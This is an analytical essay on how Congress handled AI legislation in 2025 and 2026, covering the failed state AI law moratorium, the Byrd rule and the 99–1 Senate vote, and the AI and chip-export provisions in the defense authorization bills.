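Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed an AI moratorium in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025). In testimony to Congress, he called it a "learning period" and offered it as a remedy for confusing new AI rules. The House Energy and Commerce Committee included a ten-year version in its part of the 2025 tax and spending bill. The committee released the text late on Sunday, May 11, and began its markup two days later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025).

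### The House version

The ban would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last category covered any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that materially influenced a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. The House exempted laws that mainly helped people adopt AI, requirements that applied equally to comparable technology, and criminal penalties.

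*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) estimated which existing state laws this wording would have voided. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium.

| State law | What it does | Would the ban void it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate | Likely |
| Utah SB 149 | Requires some companies to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI | Likely |
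| Texas HB 4 | Lets people opt out of some automated profiling | Possibly |
| Maine LD 1585 | Restricts government use of facial recognition | Possibly |
| California SB 896 | Governs state agencies' own use of generative AI | Unlikely |

Republicans were the lead sponsors of the Utah and Texas laws, which may help explain why so many Republican state officials later turned against the moratorium.

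Supporters and critics disagreed about how much state law the exceptions would preserve. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, said that states could still enforce broad consumer protection laws that did not single out AI, according to Privacy Daily (2025). Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, thought the text did not support any claim that it exempted generally applicable law. Courts would have had to settle the question one statute at a time.

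Obernolte has since called the ban "a messaging amendment". He told an industry conference in February 2026 that he had never expected it to get out of committee and was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He may have been playing down a defeat. The drafting suggests that someone on the committee did hope to enact the ban, because it sat in a section giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the committee was preparing to argue under the Senate's budget rules that the department could not modernize efficiently if a patchwork of state laws slowed the spread of commercial AI.

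Democrats tried and failed to strike the ban in committee. The committee approved its part of the bill 30–24 along party lines on May 14, The Markup (2025) reported. The House passed the whole bill 215–214 on May 22, according to Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

### The member who had not noticed

On June 3, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote that she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill and would have voted no if she had. The final version, which ran to 1,037 pages, had reached the House floor at 10:40 the night before the vote, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). Members had about eight hours to read the bill.

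Lack of time only partly explains the oversight. The AI clause had been public for eleven days, 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress about it, and Democrats brought it up during the floor debate. Greene appears to be the only member who publicly admitted missing the AI clause. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, also admitted missing part of the bill, but in his case it was a clause on judges' power to punish people for contempt.

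If Greene had voted no and nobody else had changed their vote, the bill would have failed 214–215. Leaders might well have found another vote, since one Republican had voted "present", but with the votes as cast, the moratorium passed the House because Greene, who supported the bill, had not read pages 278 and 279.

### What the Byrd rule allows

Congress created reconciliation in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Because reconciliation bills avoid the 60-vote threshold, the majority party would put its whole program into them if it could. The main obstacle is the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd. It requires every provision to change federal spending or revenue, and that change cannot be "merely incidental" to the provision's other purposes. A provision that has no direct budgetary effect can still qualify if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does.

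Any senator can object that a provision breaks the rule. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to overturn the decision. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, an official who advises on procedure, hears arguments from both parties before the bill reaches the floor. Leaders then usually remove whatever she advises against. Senate staff call this process the "Byrd bath".

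Weil argued that the House ban would clearly fail the test. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against a higher minimum wage, although it would have raised the pay of some federal workers and changed spending on Medicaid and food aid. She considered those effects incidental to a broad change in labor policy. The same year she advised against giving legal status to some undocumented immigrants. Overriding state AI laws had a much weaker connection to the federal budget than either proposal. Weil also thought no one could seriously claim that the Commerce Department needed a ten-year ban on state laws to update its computers.

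Republicans could have ignored the parliamentarian, because tabling an appeal against the presiding officer takes only a simple majority. But John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had refused to do this for tax and border provisions that his party cared about far more, and had compared it to killing the filibuster. Even Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for the ban in the Senate, told NOTUS that he was not sure it would survive a Byrd rule challenge.

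### A condition on broadband money

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on June 5. It would add $500 million for AI to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to extend internet access. To receive broadband money, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. This made the ban a condition on spending, the other way to satisfy the Byrd rule. Cruz also dropped the exception for criminal penalties, so in that respect his version went further than the House's.

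A later draft called the ban a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million for contracts on AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that this money helped the provision get through the Byrd bath.

Senators then argued about whether only the new $500 million or the whole program's funding was at stake. If 50 states had shared the $500 million equally, each would have received $10 million, which a state that valued its AI laws could have turned down. An equal share of the whole program would have been $849 million, which very few governors could have refused.

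Cruz said that only the new money was at stake and that taking it was voluntary. His critics pointed to the text's rules on money the Commerce Department had already committed to the states but not yet released. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) explains that the department could cancel that commitment if a state accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium. A state that took $10 million could therefore have put $849 million at risk. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also argued that the Commerce Secretary could make states accept the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans without it.

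On June 22, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had cleared the provision, a ruling that Inside Global Tech called a surprise. MacDonough reopened her review that week after Democrats and others objected that the condition might apply to the whole program. On June 27, she ruled that the provision could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

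Under this ruling, the moratorium's supporters could not force states to comply without violating the Byrd rule. Many states could have ignored the version that clearly satisfied the rule. On June 30, Cruz and Cantwell were still arguing about whether the bill contained that version or the one the parliamentarian had ruled out.

In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the text still broke the rule in two ways. They thought a court would most likely read it as covering all $42.45 billion, and that it gave private companies a right to enforce the ban. The text barred states in the program from enforcing their AI laws, and it did not make loss of funding the only penalty for doing so. Courts had interpreted similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting companies sue to block state laws. An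 AI developer could therefore have asked a federal judge to stop a state from enforcing its law, or used the moratorium as a defense if the state sued first.

A state's promise not to enforce its laws can be a condition of a grant. Arnold and Bullock argued that a lawsuit by a company with no part in the grant cannot be, because it happens long after the state has taken the money and is outside the state's control. The parliamentarian's second ruling in effect agreed with them about the promise, but she does not appear to have ruled on the lawsuit. Their distinction seems sound, but one extra sentence limiting the penalty to the new money would have met their objection, so it threatened the provision's wording more than its policy.

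### The coalition against it

The moratorium still faced political opposition after the parliamentarian approved it. Microsoft and Meta had made the provision a top priority, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). House and Senate leaders also supported it at first. But the opponents now included 17 Republican governors as well as the 40 attorneys general. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from its Democrats, lists opponents as far apart as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

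AP credits conservatives with eroding the moratorium's support. On Steve Bannon's podcast, conservative activist Mike Davis urged listeners to call their senators and demand that they reject "AI amnesty". He said he had also texted President Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Many of these conservatives had distrusted large technology companies since the pandemic, when they believed social media platforms were suppressing their views. Others objected mainly to Congress overriding the states. The moratorium's supporters answered that a patchwork of state rules would help China.

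A Senate majority could act on these objections because reconciliation gives a rider little protection on the floor. After 20 hours of debate, senators hold a "vote-a-rama", voting on one amendment after another, and leaders cannot simply prevent it by filling the amendment tree. Removing the moratorium needed only a simple majority, whereas adding a provision that breaks a budget rule can take 60 votes. A larger tax deduction for teachers failed on June 30 for that reason, with 54 senators in favor.

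Republicans had 53 Senate seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans would have to join them. With only three, the amendment would fail 50–50, as did an amendment to strike the bill's tax credit for private school scholarships (Congressional Record, 2025).

### The five-year deal

Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had publicly opposed the moratorium, and Susan Collins later co-sponsored the amendment to remove it. Those four Republicans and a united Democratic caucus would have given the amendment 51 votes. If Cruz won back one of the four, it would fail on a tie.

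On June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the pause from ten years to five and to let states keep enforcing laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects recording artists.

The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI and that AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. They concluded that the deal would probably not have protected the law Blackburn most wanted to save, partly because a comma suggested that the burden test applied to the whole list of exempt laws and not just to the last item, "common law".

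The R Street Institute defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which described the new wording as simply naming a few kinds of generally applicable law that the moratorium would exempt. But that exemption does little to protect a law aimed specifically at AI. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same objection about child safety laws. It argued that states had written many of these laws in response to new problems with algorithms and AI, so the laws "burden AI systems by design".

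The deal lasted less than a day. On Monday, Blackburn said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and her office told Axios that she now supported removing the provision altogether. She then joined Cantwell in offering the amendment to strike it.

Cruz had tried to save the rider by weakening it. The deal halved the ten-year moratorium but still failed, because its exemptions were too uncertain for the people they were meant to satisfy. Clearer exemptions might have kept Blackburn's support, but they would also have given the moratorium's supporters less of what they wanted.

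### How to read the 99–1 vote

The Senate adopted the amendment early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Cruz voted to remove his own provision. So did Mike Rounds and Bernie Moreno, two Republicans who had defended it to reporters a few weeks earlier.

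Once Blackburn withdrew her support, Cruz probably no longer had the votes to keep the provision, so senators had little reason to vote for it. Doing so would have meant defying a Republican governor or attorney general in many states, and a future election opponent could have accused them of siding with technology companies against children. Cruz tried to spare his colleagues this choice by offering to accept the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions. Axios reported that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

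The vote does not show that all 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium opposed it. The best guess from senators' earlier statements is that just over half would have voted to strike the ten-year version if the outcome had been in doubt. The five-year version might have survived if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Nobody can be sure, because other Republicans had doubts that were never tested in a vote.

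The lopsided result does show that support for the moratorium was shallow. Senators often vote for the losing side even when the outcome is clear, to please their supporters or make a point, but only Tillis did so here. The White House also gave up on the moratorium quickly. When AP asked for Sacks's reaction, the White House replied that Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill without the provision.

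Support for preemption continued after the vote. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee, promised to keep working on it, according to Inside Privacy. House Republicans tried again later that year to pass it through the annual defense bill.

### Could the moratorium have killed the bill?

Greene called the moratorium a "POISON PILL". Cruz and the House committee wanted the bill to pass, so the moratorium was not a wrecking amendment. It could still have been a killer amendment, but that would require a majority to prefer the bill without the moratorium to current law, the bill with the moratorium to the bill without it, and current law to the bill with the moratorium.

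The bill without the moratorium had a majority, though only just, at 51–50 in the Senate and 218–214 in the House.

The second condition was not met. When senators could choose between the two versions, they chose the one without the moratorium, and probably would have even if they had voted purely on their own views. The House never voted on the moratorium separately. The moratorium couldn't kill the bill because a majority of senators was able and willing to remove it first.

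If the moratorium had stayed in, perhaps because Blackburn had kept to the deal, the bill might have failed in the House, where Greene had promised to vote no. Caldwell (2025), in *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*, judged from the one-vote margin in May that Republican leaders probably could not pass the bill without her. On the July margin, they could have passed it 217–215 if she alone had switched sides. One more switch would have defeated it on a 216–216 tie, and Andrews mentions Greene as one of several members who were refusing to accept the moratorium.

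The bill could not pass the Senate if even one more Republican defected. About two hours after the Senate removed the moratorium, leaders still had not secured the 50 votes they needed, according to The Washington Times (2025), which shows that the moratorium was not the bill's main problem. No senator seems to have threatened to vote against the whole bill because of AI. Hawley talked about killing the provision, which he could do without affecting the rest of the bill.

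There are good reasons to discount the threats. Like the members who made the 76 accusations that Wilkerson studied, Greene lost nothing by calling the provision a killer while the Senate was still likely to remove it. Other House Republicans made demands about the bill and then backed down. Representative Scott Perry had said members of the conservative Freedom Caucus expected "MASSIVE improvements" from the Senate, and some members wanted deeper spending cuts. The Senate's version would add $1 trillion more to the debt than the House's, according to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, yet only two House Republicans voted against it. Trump wanted the bill by July 4 and had reportedly called the five-year deal "a terrific agreement", so he would have pressed hard for the votes.

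But Greene's promise was harder to abandon than most. She had made it publicly and repeatedly, on an issue simple enough for voters to understand, and a majority of Republican governors agreed with her. One more member in the same position would have been enough to defeat the bill in the House, unless leaders won over someone who had voted no.

The bill would probably have passed with the five-year moratorium in it, because Republicans had so much else at stake. The ten-year version would have put the bill at greater risk, though it would still have been more likely than not to pass. Both estimates are very uncertain because the vote margins were so small.

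The Democrats all opposed the bill, so if they thought the moratorium would defeat it, they had a strategic reason to keep the moratorium in. Their 47 votes and those of Cruz, Rounds and Moreno would have defeated Blackburn's amendment on a tie. Instead, every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, and Cantwell helped lead the effort. They may have doubted that the moratorium would stop the bill, in which case keeping it would have left them with both. They would also have had to tell voters at home that they had voted to suspend their own state's AI laws as a tactic.

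## AI provisions in the annual defense bill

After the Senate struck the moratorium in July 2025, its supporters needed another bill to carry it. By November, House Republican leaders were considering the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets policy for the US military. They had good reason to, because most successful federal AI legislation since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has passed as part of this bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. That is a judgment rather than a count, and there are exceptions, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers sexual deepfakes and passed as a separate bill.

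### Why the bill attracts AI provisions

Congress passes the NDAA every year, and the Senate Armed Services Committee describes the fiscal 2027 bill as the 66th. Few other bills pass so reliably, so members add many amendments that have nothing to do with defense, as the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025) points out.

The NDAA is a slightly odd must-pass bill because it authorizes military spending without providing the money, which comes from separate spending bills. If it failed, the armed forces would keep operating, although some bonuses and construction projects would lose their legal authority. The reversion point is therefore milder than a government shutdown. Much of the pressure to pass the bill probably comes from its record of passing every year, which no committee chair wants to break.

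The final bill also needs votes from both parties. The fiscal 2026 version passed 312–112 in the House and 77–20 in the Senate, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Republicans held about 220 House seats, so at least 90 Democrats must have voted for it. In the Senate, the 53 Republicans needed seven more votes to end debate.

Earlier versions of the bill can be much more partisan than the final one. Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee called the final text a "vast improvement" on the bill the House first passed. A provision that only one party likes can therefore pass the House and still be dropped from the final text.

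A handful of people settle that text. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, addressed its requests to four members of Congress, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each chamber's armed services committee (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026)). A provision outside those committees' subject normally also needs approval from the committee that covers it, such as banking or commerce, as with the spending packages that Reynolds and Hanson studied.

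Other members have little time to react. In 2025, the negotiators released their text on the night of Sunday, December 7, a few days late because the chambers were still settling disputes, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). President Trump signed the bill 11 days later.

Congress used the NDAA to make wider policy long before AI became a major subject. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) cites the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons and began as a proposed NDAA amendment. The fiscal 2019 bill effectively banned the government from using certain equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

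### What Congress enacted in December 2025

GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), a guide for government contractors, counts nearly three times as many AI measures in the fiscal 2026 law as in the previous year's. The measures fill one title of the law and appear in many other places across its 1,259 pages.

Some provisions set rules for testing AI. Section 1533 gives the Defense Department until June 2026 to set up a team to assess AI models and until June 2027 to complete a framework for those assessments, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles, and the department will use it on all its major AI systems. Section 1513 orders security standards for AI that will become binding on contractors.

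Section 1535 creates a committee of senior defense officials to plan for much more advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The law does not define that term, but an earlier version of the bill defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most mental tasks.

Section 1532 bars the Defense Department from using AI models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by companies linked to its funder, and Section 6604 keeps the DeepSeek app off the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

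Almost all of these provisions apply to the government's own use of AI. The main exception is the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which restricts private American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and other sensitive technologies. It authorizes $150 million a year for two years for enforcement, about nine times the annual amount the Treasury requested for such a program in early 2024.

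A provision left out of the defense bill one year can evidently be included in a later one, as the COINS Act's restrictions on outbound investment were. The fiscal 2025 bill contained no such restrictions and only required a plan for monitoring outbound investment, as Axios (2024) reported. That bill also left out the renewal of a national quantum program and the authorization of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power.

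Enactment does not guarantee much either. Kraus contrasts the testing rules with the Pentagon's own AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The officials who wrote that strategy will also write the assessment framework, so the framework could be weaker than Congress intended.

### The second attempt at preemption

In mid-November 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the NDAA. On November 18, Trump urged Congress to put a single federal standard in the defense bill or pass it separately. The next day, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were "again shopping language" to do this.

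Some wording was therefore circulating in private, but the leaders never published any. Nobody outside the talks could tell whether the wording would repeat the ten-year moratorium, shorten it, or replace state laws with federal rules. This spared the leaders a fight over details like the one that had ended the Cruz–Blackburn deal. But it left them with no published exemptions to offer, and opponents could assume the worst.

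Many of the summer's opponents objected again. Attorneys general from both parties sent Congress another letter, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called the idea a subsidy for big technology companies. The most damaging doubts probably came from inside the defense committees. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, counted Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, among the Republicans "throwing cold water" on the plan. He had a defense bill to pass and nothing obvious to gain by adding this dispute to it.

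On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption and that leaders would look for others. The text released five days later did not include preemption, which MeriTalk noted had Trump's support but had met resistance from both parties. Trump turned to an executive order instead.

Preemption was more likely left out because it would have endangered the bill, or because Scalise could not get the other negotiators to accept it, than because it had little to do with defense. Scalise was right that the subject fit poorly, since state AI laws mostly deal with matters like hiring, consumer protection and children's safety. But the same bill gave local police powers against dangerous drones and set rules for private investors, so a loose connection to defense did not keep a provision out.

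In one way, the NDAA suited preemption better than the budget bill had, because neither the Byrd rule nor the vote-a-rama applies to the NDAA. If the negotiators had put preemption in the final text and leaders had blocked amendments, members would have had to accept preemption or reject the whole defense bill.

The hard part was therefore getting preemption into the text. Preemption falls mainly under the jurisdiction of the commerce committees. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had helped lead the July effort to remove the moratorium, and under the usual practice she could have refused to clear the provision. Republican leaders could have overruled her, but they would then have needed Democratic votes to pass the resulting bill.

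The final Senate vote gives a rough idea of the risk. The bill received 77 votes, 17 more than it needed to end debate, assuming senators would have voted the same way on both questions. If preemption had driven away 18 of those senators, the bill would have stalled. Every Democrat had voted to remove the moratorium in July, so there were more than enough potential defectors among Democrats alone, and a few Republicans might have joined them.

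It is doubtful that 18 senators would have blocked a defense bill over state AI laws. Many of them valued the rest of the bill highly, and voting against military policy in December is uncomfortable. But Republican leaders had reasons to drop the provision even if they did not expect defeat. A delay of a few weeks would have been embarrassing, and they could try again on another bill. They also avoided a second recorded vote on an idea that had lost 99–1.

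### The GAIN AI Act

The same negotiators dropped a measure on chip exports that had come much closer to passing. Under the GAIN AI Act (short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), chipmakers would have had to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it, and the Senate included it in the defense bill it passed in October 2025.

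Negotiators dropped the measure even though the Senate had passed it. They write one text for both chambers and can leave out what either has approved. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied to have the measure removed, and the White House backed the company, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. At a hearing a year later, Banks told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* puts the company's wider campaign to sell chips to China at $10 million.

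White House opposition probably mattered more than the money. Republicans controlled both chambers, and their leaders did not much want to send Trump a defense bill with a trade restriction he disliked, so he would not have had to threaten a veto. Krutz found that congressional leaders sometimes use a large package to get a measure past a president, but that makes most sense when they want to defy him, and in 2025 they mostly did not.

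Preemption did not make it into the defense bill because it lacked Democratic support, even though Trump backed it. The GAIN AI Act, the chip measure, had a Senate majority but failed without White House support.

In January 2026, the Trump administration published a rule that allows exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) says that the rule incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act, though Banks has an interest in saying so. If he is right, the measure's backers got part of what they wanted from an administration that had helped to defeat them, but the administration could change the rule without asking Congress.

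### A harder year for the vehicle

The fiscal 2027 bill met opposition in both chambers before Congress had settled its AI provisions. On July 14, 2026, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate version because they opposed the war in Iran and the bill's cost. Eight days later, the House passed its own version by only 216–212, mostly along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

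The House also added a major rider to the bill. The special rule for the debate required the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements, to be attached to the defense bill before it went to the Senate. The voting bill had already stalled there, and Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes for it. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the voting bill.

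These votes show how much the bill's must-pass status depends on the calendar. Democrats risked little by voting no in July, because Congress normally finishes the NDAA in December and they could expect another version. Voting no on the year's final version is much harder. The House majority could likewise attach the voting bill in July knowing that negotiators might remove it later.

By December 4, the negotiators had still not published a compromise text, although Bloomberg had reported that it could come out that week.

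### Chip controls in the fiscal 2027 bill

Supporters of export controls came back in 2026 with three bills instead of one.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.
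- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, in order to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML. Allied countries would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

According to *Tech* (2026), posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, all three were in the Senate's manager's amendment in July. A manager's amendment is a package of changes assembled by the leaders of the committee in charge. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of each with bipartisan support. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the push in the Senate against considerable opposition from the technology industry. The administration had not taken a public position.

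The sponsors cut the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. They also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would allow it with American permission. These changes were in effect weakening amendments, and they probably made the bills easier to pass.

In November, allegations of Chinese espionage involving Nvidia added to the pressure. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described the three measures as up only for "possible inclusion". On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's committee oversees export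 controls, and Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measures. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

The measures were in the Senate draft four months before the allegations, so the scandal cannot explain how they got there. But the GAIN AI Act had also reached a Senate text and then disappeared in the final talks. If the scandal made a difference, it was most likely at this last stage, by making it more awkward for Nvidia and the White House to resist openly. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain.

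### The antitrust exemption

Antitrust law prohibits many agreements between competitors. AI companies that want to warn one another about a stolen model, or agree on how to respond to a dangerous one, may worry that a court would treat this as collusion. Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a safe harbor for such cooperation in the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a separate bill they introduced on July 23, 2026.

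The exemption would cover good-faith cooperation against several risks. According to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, these include theft of models by foreign adversaries, cyberattacks on AI systems, AI-enabled biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over advanced AI. One of the threats is distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

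In June, Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, had filed a similar amendment to the House defense bill with the House Rules Committee (2026). Its exemption was narrow, because a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it had probably acted in good faith and "exclusively" for a permitted purpose. Sharing details of a cyberattack should pass that test easily, but an agreement between two companies to delay a dangerous model might not. The delay would also reduce competition between them, so a court could doubt that safety was their only motive.

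In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the bill earlier that year, and that the effort had taken on new importance as the debate over AI safety grew. In early December, it was still unclear whether the compromise would include the exemption.

It is a strong candidate for inclusion in several respects. Its supporters include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which seldom all back the same bill. It costs little, and its sponsors present it as a defense against Chinese spying. But antitrust law belongs to the judiciary committees, whose leaders may not want the armed services committees to write exceptions to it. A quiet objection from one of those leaders could keep the proposal out of the defense bill.

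### Military AI, preemption and calls for a clean bill

Limits on the military's own AI plainly belong in a defense bill. The fiscal 2026 law increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons and gave Congress access to the Pentagon's legal analysis of them. LawAI reports that autonomous weapons and AI procurement came up again when the committees drafted the fiscal 2027 bill. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to go further and ensure that the Pentagon develops these systems safely, ethically and legally.

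The main obstacle to these proposals is the administration, whose AI strategy aims to remove anything that slows the technology down. They don't need support from a committee with no interest in the military. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) observed that Congress and the Pentagon had already spent a year in public disagreement. That could push members toward stricter oversight or make the final negotiations harder. The outcome will remain unclear until the compromise text appears.

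No public attempt to add preemption to the fiscal 2027 bill seems to have emerged by early December. Supporters of preemption had a reason to try, because Democrats had just won control of both chambers starting in January 2027, and this was the last defense bill Republicans would manage before then. But the supporters still needed Democratic votes, and Democrats could wait a month. The text was not yet public, so a late addition remained possible but unlikely.

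Some people wanted the bill to carry no riders at all. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued that a "clean" bill would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. His argument is mainly an objection to chip controls. Calls for a clean bill are often aimed at particular riders in this way, and a critic of the SAVE America Act could call for one while being content to keep the chip bills.

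The complaint about process is weaker against the chip bills than it was against preemption in 2025. A House committee had approved all three chip bills, and their sponsors had argued for them in public for months, whereas the preemption language of November 2025 was never published.

### What the accepted provisions have in common

| Provision | Main committees | Support and opposition | Result |
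|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI testing, fiscal 2026 | Armed services | Part of the bipartisan deal | Enacted |
| DeepSeek bans, fiscal 2026 | Armed services, intelligence | Part of the bipartisan deal | Enacted |
| Outbound investment | Banking and finance | Part of the bipartisan deal | Absent in 2024, enacted in 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act, fiscal 2026 | Banking, foreign affairs | Passed by the Senate; White House and Nvidia opposed | Dropped |
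| Preemption, fiscal 2026 | Commerce | White House in favor; Democrats and some Republicans opposed | Dropped before the final text |
| Three chip bills, fiscal 2027 | Banking, foreign affairs | Leaders in both parties in favor; much of the industry opposed | Leaders agreed to include them; text not yet published |
| Antitrust exemption, fiscal 2027 | Judiciary | Sponsors from both parties | Undecided |

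The enacted provisions concern either the government's own use of AI or competition with China. The GAIN AI Act also concerned China, and supporters of preemption said it would help the country compete with China, but neither measure was enacted. A link to national security may help a provision get considered, but it does not guarantee that the provision will survive the final talks.

Committee jurisdiction doesn't determine which provisions become law either. A provision that belongs to the armed services committees has an advantage because fewer people have to agree to it. But the COINS Act came from outside those committees and became law, while the GAIN AI Act, which fell under much the same outside committees, did not.

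Bipartisan support comes closer to being a requirement. Every enacted provision in the table had enough of it to survive the negotiations, and preemption did not. The GAIN AI Act also had support from both parties but was not enacted.

All of this fits the idea that a provision needs the consent of everyone who can block it: the four armed services leaders, the relevant committees, party leaders and, at least when the president's party runs Congress, the White House. But this explanation is too easy to apply afterward, because whenever a provision disappears, someone will turn out to have objected. With only seven cases, several possible causes and negotiations held in private, almost any sensible account would fit.

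The table also contains only provisions that attracted attention. Leaders reject many others without any press coverage, and these might look quite different.

The GAIN AI Act and the 2026 chip bills have nearly the same subject, committees and leading sponsor, so if the chip bills become law, those features cannot explain why the earlier measure failed. But the content of the bills, the evidence of smuggling, the November allegations and Nvidia's public position all changed between the two attempts, so it would be hard to say which change mattered.

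By December 4, the congressional leaders and committee chairs whose approval was needed had reportedly approved the three chip bills. If their consent determines what is included, the bills should be in the compromise text. If the bills are missing, the most likely explanation is that the White House objected late and that its objection outweighed the agreement of every committee involved.

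## Spending bills and conditions on federal money

Congress is under even more pressure to pass the annual spending bills than the defense policy bill, because federal agencies have to halt much of their work if their money runs out. Spending bills also have their own kind of rider, the limitation rider, a clause that forbids using the bill's money for a stated purpose and usually starts with "none of the funds".

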